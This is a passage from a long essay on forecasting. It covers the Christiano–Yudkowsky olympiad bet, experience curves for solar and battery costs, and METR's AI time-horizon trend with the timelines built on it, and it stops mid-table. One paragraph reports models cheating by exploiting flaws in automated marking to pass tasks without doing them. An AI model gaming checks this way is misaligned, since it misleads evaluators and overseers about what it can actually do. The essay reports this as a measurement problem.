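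In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, working with a second system for geometry, solved four of the six problems and finished one point short of gold. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* used this result as its baseline for the following year. The systems solved problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. But AlphaProof failed to solve problem 3, which counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. The systems also took up to three days on a problem, far beyond the time limit.

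In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had reached a gold-medal score. Both models solved the same five problems for 35 points, the minimum for gold. Neither solved problem 6, so the outcome Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen, but the gold medal, which he had given 8%, did. The market was to resolve to yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and a commenter under the original bet reported that it had resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation.

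### One bit

Yudkowsky never named a figure above 16%, so Christiano scored the bet at exactly 16% against 8%. The possible gains were

$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1\text{ bit for Yudkowsky}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx0.13\text{ bit for Christiano}.$$

So Yudkowsky gained one bit, meaning that an observer who had trusted both men equally, and who treated their numbers as carefully worked out from their views, should now trust him twice as much as Christiano. Christiano first wrote roughly that, then moved it to a footnote after a reader called it far too strong. The reader would have raised Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%, since neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to update very little.

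He had also explained in advance why the bet would test so little. It was "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. It barely tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend in olympiad results to extrapolate. It also did not test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving, and his theory allowed for jumps in neglected fields. AI Impacts' method could not have measured a jump here, because it needs an earlier trend.

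But he also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast AI takeoff from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, that treats the medal as 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be very fast as if it won't, which is slightly more than one bit of evidence. Such a large update is hard to reconcile with his view that the bet had little bearing on his main reasons for expecting gradual progress. He may have been thinking of how the medal would be won, because he wrote that a win would suggest that engineering effort matters more than steadily scaling up models. Two of the largest AI companies later succeeded with language models, which arguably fits his view better than Yudkowsky's.

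Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds a separate reason for caution, that the problems happened to be uninformative. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25 for difficulty and the unsolved one at 50, a level he calls "brutal". The gold medals therefore placed AI's ability only somewhere between medium and brutal. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 on an American contest that spring. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. On a more typical paper with two hard problems, the same models might have solved only four, which is enough for gold in some years and not in others.

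Epoch AI did see one real advance, in reliability. The models had a single attempt at each problem, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps.

### A basket of trends

Christiano got his probability by going through old exam papers, and Yudkowsky got his by doubling a number that someone showed him. Neither derived his probability from a theory of how AI will transform the world. After the gold medals, one commenter admitted losing track of which models the disagreement had come from.

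The bet would have been weak evidence even if both numbers had followed from the theories. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only

$$0.16\times1-0.84\times0.13\approx0.05\text{ bits},$$

so the two would have needed about 20 independent bets like this one to produce a single bit on average.

Cotra had suggested a bet closer to what Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about, which was how often trends break. They could pick a basket of AI tests, extend each trend, and bet on how many results would come in well above it within two or three years. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to predict which trends would break. Suppose Christiano expected 10% of them to break upward and Yudkowsky expected 25%. With 20 independent trends, whoever was right could expect to gain between two and three bits, about 50 times as much as from the olympiad bet. Yudkowsky liked the principle,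 but doubted that they could agree on what counts as a break, or that their probabilities would still differ once both had looked at the data.

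## Cost curves: technologies whose prices were forecast from past trends

Cotra's basket of AI tests would have measured how often trends break. Researchers have run a similar test on the prices of manufactured goods, for which decades of yearly figures exist. Their test gives forecasters an error range checked against thousands of earlier forecasts, which neither the growth record nor the history of electricity provides.

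### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law began as an observation about transistors on a chip. Researchers who study costs use the name for a more general rule, that the cost of one unit of a technology, after inflation, falls by a fixed percentage every year:

$$c_t=B\,e^{-at}.$$

Here $c_t$ is the cost in year $t$, $a$ is the rate of decline and $B$ sets the starting level. Wright's law, also called the experience curve, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. Under this rule, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles:

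$$c_t=B\,x_t^{-w},$$

where $x_t$ is cumulative production. Each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $w$ at 0.38, so each doubling cuts the price by about 23%.

The two rules suggest different causes. If every factory closed for five years, costs would keep falling under Moore's law but not under Wright's. But in 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the rules give the same forecast whenever cumulative production grows at a steady rate $g$, because then $w=a/g$. The solar figures fit this well. The price fell at a rate of $a=0.121$ a year and cumulative production grew at $g=0.318$, so $a/g$ is again 0.38.

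Sahal's formula also gives a reason not to read too much into $w$. In the same data, geothermal electricity and Danish wind turbines both got cheaper by 4% or 5% a year. But costs fell by 47% per doubling of cumulative production for geothermal electricity and by 5% for wind turbines. The gap is mainly due to cumulative production of wind turbines growing about seven times as fast. The difference in $w$ therefore doesn't show that geothermal engineers learned more from each plant.

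In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Moore's and Wright's laws against four other rules. They collected price and production data for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, covering 10 to 39 years each. They backtested each rule on every technology, starting from many different years.

| Rule | What the cost depends on | Result |
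|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright with a one-year delay | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Much like Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, but a little worse at long range |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Current and cumulative production | Worse at long range |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well but forecast badly |

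"Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress" dropped Nordhaus's rule and analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five rules. By its fitted formula, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between rules.

The two rules with an extra explanatory variable did worst in the long run or failed outright. An extra variable makes it easier for a formula to fit chance fluctuations in a short series, and those fluctuations don't repeat. With 10 to 39 yearly figures per technology, a forecaster who tried to include more of the causes usually lost accuracy, though this doesn't show that costs have only one cause.

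### How wrong a forecast should be

Nagy and colleagues measured how large forecast errors had been across many technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large they should be for a single technology. They treated the logarithm of its cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t.$$

Each year the logarithm of the price changes by a constant amount $\mu$, the drift, plus a random shock $n_t$ with standard deviation $K$. The drift is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Shocks don't fade in this model. If a shortage of materials raises the price this year, next year's forecast starts from the higher price. A forecaster who fits a trend line to the data would instead expect the price to return to the line.

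A forecast for $h$ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and their total has a variance of $K^2h$. The forecaster may also have the drift slightly wrong, because the estimate comes from only $m$ years of past changes and has a variance of $K^2/m$. A mistake in the drift repeats every year, so after $h$ years it contributes $K^2h^2/m$. The variance of the forecast error is therefore

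$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

As an illustration, take a drift of −0.10, $K=0.15$ and 33 years of data, which were roughly the values for solar panels in 2013. The median forecast for ten years ahead is $e^{-1}$, or 37% of today's cost. The variance is

$$0.15^2\times\left(10+\frac{100}{33}\right)\approx 0.293,$$

so the standard deviation is 0.54, and the 95% range is $e^{-1\pm1.96\times0.54}$, or about 13% to 106% of today's cost. Even after a generation of steady decline, this technology has about a 3% chance of costing more in ten years than it does now. With only five years of data, the range would be 7% to 184%.

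Technologies that improve slowly are often easier to forecast. Geothermal electricity had a drift of −0.05 and a $K$ of only 0.02. With 25 years of data, the same formula gives a range of 52% to 70%. Farmer and Lafond found that $K$ tends to rise with the speed of improvement, so the technologies people most want to forecast usually have the widest ranges.

Farmer and Lafond then ran a backtest on 53 technologies. Using six years of prices at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. Most of the series were too short to test on their own, so they divided each error by the technology's $K$, which put transistors and polystyrene on the same scale, and pooled the results. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted.

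The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, and bad years tend to follow bad ones. So Farmer and Lafond let 63% of each shock carry over into the following year, which brought the predicted errors into line with the actual ones. This also widens the range in the example from 13–106% to 9–153%. They chose 63% because it matched the errors in this backtest, so the match is not an independent test. Averaging separate estimates for each technology gave only about 25%, too low to explain the errors. But the single added number gave roughly the right errors for forecasts of almost any length up to 20 years, which choosing it to fit the backtest did not guarantee.

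For solar panels, the method bases the median forecast on solar's own past prices. The 63% and the evidence that the error range can be trusted come from the other technologies. The reference class is therefore a set of earlier forecasts made by the same method. This partly answers Kokotajlo's complaint about extending trends, because Farmer and Lafond checked how well extending them had worked.

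A forecaster can predict the cost of solar panels without knowing why it falls, because dozens of technologies behave similarly, each has one quantity to measure (the cost of a unit), and there is a new figure every year. By contrast, Hanson's record of two accelerations was too short for him to check an error range.

### What modellers expected of solar power

A solar panel able to produce one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82. Economists who advise governments on climate policy generally expected much slower progress after that.

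Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections that nine modelling teams had made of the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020. On average, the teams projected that costs would fall by 2.6% a year, and none projected a fall of as much as 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projected rate would have cut costs by 23%, while the actual rate cut them by 80%. The International Energy Agency's projections of the cost of solar electricity were also far too high, even in its scenarios with the fastest innovation.

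The modellers called these figures projections, not forecasts. Their models search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target, and some use Wright's law. Without constraints, a model that uses Wright's law may add solar plants impossibly fast, because each plant makes the next one cheaper. Modellers prevented this by limiting how fast plants could be built and by setting a floor below which costs could not fall. Way and colleagues found no evidence for such floors, and actual costs fell below several of them.

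Experts have also underestimated costs. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Not all experts were wrong about solar, either. In a 2008 survey, experts estimated the probability that panels would cost less than $0.30 a watt by 2030, and their answers were broadly similar to what the random walk implies.

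Way and colleagues applied a version of Wright's law with error ranges to past data on solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). For the first three, most later costs fell within the 95% ranges. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their ranges were wide enough to cover the errors. However, the backtest used actual figures for later production, which nobody would have had at the time.

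### The 2013 forecast in 2026

Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast is a better test, because it started from the 2013 price and didn't use later production data. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year and gave a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula, with the 63% correction, gives a median of $0.22 a watt for 2026 and a 95% range of $0.04 to $1.21, in 2013 dollars.

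Solar panels have no single world price to compare with this. Chinese panels sold for export at $0.106 a watt in autumn 2026, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). PV Tech's *European PV module prices inch downwards in September* (2026) reports an average of $0.128 in Europe that month for the cheapest common type. US prices were far higher, with a median of $0.28 in the first quarter, up from $0.25 in early 2025, according to pv magazine's *US solar module prices face upward pressure* (2026). The article attributes the rise to import duties and rules against foreign suppliers. The table adjusts these prices for inflation of about 40% since 2013.

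| Market | Price per watt in 2026 | In 2013 dollars | Chance the forecast gave of a price this low |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, for export | $0.106 | $0.08 | 10% |
| Europe | $0.128 | $0.09 | 15% |
| United States | $0.28 | $0.20 | 45% |

All three prices are inside the range, but the range was so wide that this wasn't hard. A more demanding test is to compare Farmer and Lafond's forecast with a 2013 forecast that has the same spread but no expected change in price. Theirs scores about 4.4 bits better on the Chinese price and 1.9 bits better on the American price. So using the trend improved the forecast considerably, even though Chinese prices fell well below the median.

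Some of that extra fall may not last. Both laws describe production costs, but most of the solar data are prices. When an industry builds too many factories, prices can fall faster than costs for a few years and then recover. SMM's *Inventory Replenishment and High Production Pressure Cause Module Prices to Loosen Again* (2026) describes Chinese manufacturers with large unsold stocks selling at close to their cash costs.

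Nagy and colleagues had made their own forecast for electricity from household solar systems. They expected it to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The ranges show how much error they expected, but they warned that these were not confidence limits. This forecast is therefore harder to score than the one for panels, because we can't say how often the result should have fallen outside the ranges.

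Batteries have also kept getting cheaper. Pack prices fell 20% in 2024, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025), and another 8% in 2025, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), for a combined fall of 26%. Way and colleagues put the long-run decline at close to 10% a year, which would have given 19% over the two years. BloombergNEF expected a fall of only 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). A fast year followed by a slow one is normal for a random walk, so these few figures are too little evidence to tell whether the trend has changed. BloombergNEF also attributes part of the 2025 fall to too many factories, as with solar panels.

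### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. Of the other 13, some had flat prices and some had too little data to tell. Nuclear electricity had become more expensive, with a drift of +0.13 a year. This selection makes the method look better than it should, because they used each technology's whole price history to decide which to keep. A forecaster partway through those histories could not have known which technologies would later count as improving.

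Nuclear power shows how serious this could be. In the 1970s it was spreading about as fast as solar and wind power have recently, so Wright's law would have predicted a rapid fall in its cost. Its cost rose instead, partly because of spending on safety. Farmer and Lafond's error range, centred on a trend estimated early on, would have been little help to a utility that had ordered a reactor expecting reactors to get cheaper.

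The original 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Nagy and his collaborators took most of the data from published work, much of it about experience curves, and people rarely publish an experience curve for something that doesn't get cheaper. Many of the chemicals come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group, which had made its name partly by promoting experience curves. Way and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority" of technologies. They mention oil, coal and gas, whose prices have no clear trend over 140 years, and carbon capture, which has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

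Before using these methods, a forecaster has to decide whether a technology belongs to the small group that improves. For solar panels in 2013 this was easy, because there were 33 years of falling prices. A new type of reactor or a machine that nobody has sold yet has no price history, so the forecaster has to argue from what it is made of and how people will build it. Even a long trend can change, as Moore's law might if machines take over chip design from human engineers. Farmer and Lafond did include technologies whose trends changed partway, and found that such breaks were not common or large enough to spoil the forecasts overall.

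### From price to production and use

Using Wright's law to predict a technology's cost in a given year requires a forecast of its production. In their backtest of 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues used actual production figures instead. Even so, Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, and errors in that prediction could easily erase the difference.

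In an aside in their paper, Farmer and Lafond extended the past growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. This extrapolation will miss by a wide margin, because solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. They had warned that the extrapolation lacked good error estimates and that production seems more likely than cost to leave its trend.

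Solar production has therefore grown more slowly than its old trend, while Chinese panel prices have fallen faster than theirs. Under Wright's law, slower growth in production should have slowed the fall in cost. A surplus of factories could explain the difference, or $w$ may have changed.

Whether production itself lowers costs matters most for policy. Way and colleagues compared three ways of supplying the world's energy and concluded that a rapid move to solar, wind and batteries would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting damage from climate change. They preferred Wright's law because it lets investment lower future costs. But cheaper panels also lead people to buy more panels, so production and cost would move together even if manufacturers learned nothing from production. The backtests can't separate these explanations,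 because production grew steadily in nearly all the data. Nagy and colleagues suggested looking for cases where production suddenly speeds up, since Wright's law would then predict a faster fall in cost and Moore's law would not. Way and colleagues repeated their calculations with Moore's law and reached similar conclusions, so their result doesn't depend entirely on production driving costs down.

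The price of a component also leaves out much of what a buyer pays. Battery packs for grid storage cost $70 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, but a complete storage system cost $117, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). Solar panels likewise need land, wiring, labour and often storage. Farmer and Lafond noted that these other costs had fallen more slowly than panel prices, but they lacked consistent data on these costs, so they did not forecast the full cost of solar electricity.

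Farmer and Lafond's method can also give the chance that one technology will become cheaper than another. They imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose price did not fall on average. If solar prices fell 10% a year, solar would need $\ln 3/0.10\approx 11$ years to catch up, so they gave solar an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. This predicts a particular event using the same data as the price forecast. Forecasting how many people would switch to solar requires further assumptions about power lines, permits and what people do for electricity at night.

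## The trend in the length of tasks AI can do

Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels because a dollar per watt meant much the same in 2013 as it had in 1980. For a long time AI had no unit like that. Researchers would write a test, AI systems would master it within a few years, and nobody could compare scores on the next test with scores on the last. Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, gives the example of someone in 2013 with a chart of speech-recognition scores, who might have guessed the scores for 2015 but had no way of knowing that reading comprehension would take off after 2016.

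In March 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, proposed measuring the difficulty of tasks in a common unit, the time a skilled person takes to do them.

### From human hours to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person a few seconds, and 14 take eight hours or more. METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they could, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. It used estimates for tasks without reliable timings. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and a program marked the results.

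For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $b$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is $h$, the task length at which the curve passes through one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%, which works out as $h\times4^{-1/b}$.

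OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* when the model came out. These figures imply a $b$ of about 0.8, so each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

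A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the AI's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

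### The seven-month trend as a forecast

GPT-2, released in 2019, failed every task that took people more than a minute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between the two releases, perhaps faster in 2024. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported that if this continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

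That forecast gives a range of dates for a measurable quantity and requires no theory of how AI works. We can start checking it before 2028. The predicted values in the table start from METR's first estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes, and double every 207 days, or just under seven months. The measured values come from METR's (2026) table comparing its old and new estimates, and all use the original tasks.

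| Model | Released | Forecast (hours) | Measured (hours) | METR's confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.8–2.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.1–4.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.4–6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 1.8–21.1 |

All four intervals contain the forecast, so no single model refutes it. But all four models beat it, by between 26% and 107%. (These are not four independent results, because the models attempted the same tasks.)

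Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, beat the forecast by far more. METR's newer task suite puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes. Extending the old trend from there gives a forecast of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6's release date, but METR measured about 12 hours. The old trend would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, 13 months later.

METR had changed the measurement in the meantime. In January 2026 it expanded the suite to 228 tasks and changed the software that runs them, and in March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' values by up to about a fifth. The January changes and chance variation between runs raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. The interval for Opus 4.6 was also wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. But even the bottom of that interval is well above 3.2 hours, and models were already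 beating the forecast on the old tasks. The trend had probably sped up, though the factor of nearly four is too uncertain to take literally.

Cotra, who now works at METR, made a more careful forecast on 14 January 2026. Her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case the recent pace was a better guide. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

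A forecast based on a related trend was also too low. Some researchers had measured the length of tasks that models can do without first writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they expected this time horizon to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks used to measure it.

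### Which years to count

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times for the same measure, depending on when the fit begins. The projections here apply each doubling time to the 5.3 hours that Claude Opus 4.5 scored on the new suite in November 2025.

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon on 3 September 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours | July 2028 |
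| Since 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours | February 2027 |

The dates in the three rows differ by up to 17 months, even though the rows use the same method, the same starting point and overlapping data. Choosing which years of data to include means choosing a reference class. A forecaster who uses data from 2019 onward assumes that progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 tells us about progress today, while one who uses only data from 2024 onward thinks that the newest models belong to a different class and accepts a trend based on only a few of them.

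One argument for the shorter window takes the inside view. Around 2024, developers began training models heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. If that caused the faster pace, the earlier years are a poor guide. But the pace could then drop again once this training takes up so much of the computing budget that developers can't keep multiplying it. A forecaster who knows only the horizons can't tell whether the faster pace will last.

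The estimated doubling time depends on which tasks are included as well as which years. For models since 2023, the old suite gave a doubling time of 165 days, compared with 131 for the new one. METR thought the added tasks came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR found models such as Astra could do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. If a week is 40 hours, that is closest to the bottom row. It is also at the upper edge of Cotra's range, with four months of the year left. But the figure is second-hand and comes from yet another set of tasks, so the match shouldn't count for much.

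### Running out of long tasks

METR needed those new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy for the best models. To find where a model starts to fail, METR has to include tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of these. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated".

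With so few long tasks, one or two extra successes can move the top of the curve by many hours, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein telling people that "extremely noisy" was meant seriously. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

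Anthropic's next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR then noted on its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating also made the results harder to measure. A model can sometimes satisfy the marking program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in how the program checks the answer. Human reviewers look for such runs and change their scores, which makes little difference if there are few of them. By June 2026, the choice of how to score cheating could change the result as much as the model's ability did. That month METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the cheating, and did not consider them robust.

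*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, includes far longer tasks and some that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one judgment task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So the exponential trend continued on tasks whose answers a program can check, but nobody has a comparable series of measurements for tasks that call for judgment.

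METR has also tried an alternative to task length, which is the amount of money one can spend on a problem before human researchers become better value than AI. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models stopped being the cheaper option at between $0 and $3,300. This measure is closer to what forecasters of AI research want to know, but it covers one project at one time, so it doesn't show a trend yet.

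### How long a task must an automated coder do?

People outside the field wouldn't notice AI reaching a horizon of 40 hours or a year. The best-known attempt to use the trend to predict an event they would notice comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work.

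The group's original method uses the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon an automated coder would need. METR's data provide the first two, although the doubling time depends on which years are included. The third is a linking assumption that each forecaster has to make by judgment.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Among the reasons, Kokotajlo had cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one. With a doubling every four months, that change alone moves the date by

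$$4\times\log_2 3\approx 6.3\text{ months}.$$

He had also reduced the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which matters more. As a simplified example, start from an 80% horizon of 4 hours, roughly where Claude Mythos Preview was in early 2026, and count 2,000 working hours to the year. A three-year horizon is then 10.6 doublings away, which takes 58 months at the old pace and 42 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year brings it down to 36. (The group's own model lets growth accelerate as AI helps with research, so its dates are earlier than these.)

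Because the horizon grows exponentially, a mistake in the threshold changes the predicted date fairly little. If the horizon doubles every four months and an automated coder needs ten times the horizon Kokotajlo assumed, it would arrive only 13 months later. But this assumes that some horizon is enough for an automated coder, which we don't know.

But METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. An AI could in principle do very long tasks of this kind and still be unable to replace an engineer who has to work out what needs doing. In August, the forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and preferred the forecasts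 based on speedup.

Kokotajlo lowered the threshold because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive. It is reasonable to revise a threshold after using a model, but Opus 4.6 had also raised the measured trend, so it shortened his forecast twice. If a forecaster can move the threshold after seeing the results, a missed date provides little evidence about the trend. The event is also hard to observe. No company is likely to be offered a choice between all its engineers and all its AI, so people would have to argue about what it would have chosen.

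### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The scenario describes events month by month, so readers could start checking it almost at once.

The scenario's forecast looked bad at first. In August 2025, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while one of the scenario's curves reached about four hours by the end of the year. A commenter under tdo's post called this strong evidence against the curve and couldn't see how any model that year would do eight times better than GPT-5. Another noted that the best score on a standard programming test was 75%, while the scenario's forecast for the end of that month was 85%.

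Claude Mythos Preview reached an 80% horizon of about four hours, only a few months later than the scenario predicted. Nine months of the scenario had taken roughly twelve in reality, so progress was at about three-quarters of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and colleagues had graded the scenario's predictions themselves and got a somewhat lower figure, about 65%. At that pace, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months, and they calculated that the automated coder would arrive in 2028.

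By November they were using a different measure, based on METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

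Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up that large by November. The outcome therefore carried more than 4.6 bits of surprise, which is a lot for one observation. The forecasters changed their dates and began looking for what was wrong with the model.

The observation is itself uncertain. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and outsiders can't settle the question without it. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

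### Benchmark hours and office hours

Critics have long doubted that horizons are a good guide to how AI performs in real work. METR itself found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and it wrote when it published the first results that the best models still couldn't reliably do the job of a remote assistant (METR 2025). Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks rarely penalize mistakes or involve working with others, and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

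Some of these problems affect the level of the trend but not its slope. If METR's contractors take five times as long as people who know the project, every horizon is five times too high, but the doubling time stays the same. A given real-world ability then arrives $\log_2 5\approx2.3$ doublings later than the trend predicts, or about nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. The problem is more serious if the gap between tests and real work grows as tasks get longer or models get better, because the slope is then wrong too.

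The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it does grow. He used figures from inside AI companies to estimate 80% horizons on real research work in 2026. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates from test scores were 33 and 41 times as high, and he thought the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high.

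OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

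We can draw METR's curve through those two pairs of figures, treating the tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of the ranges.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
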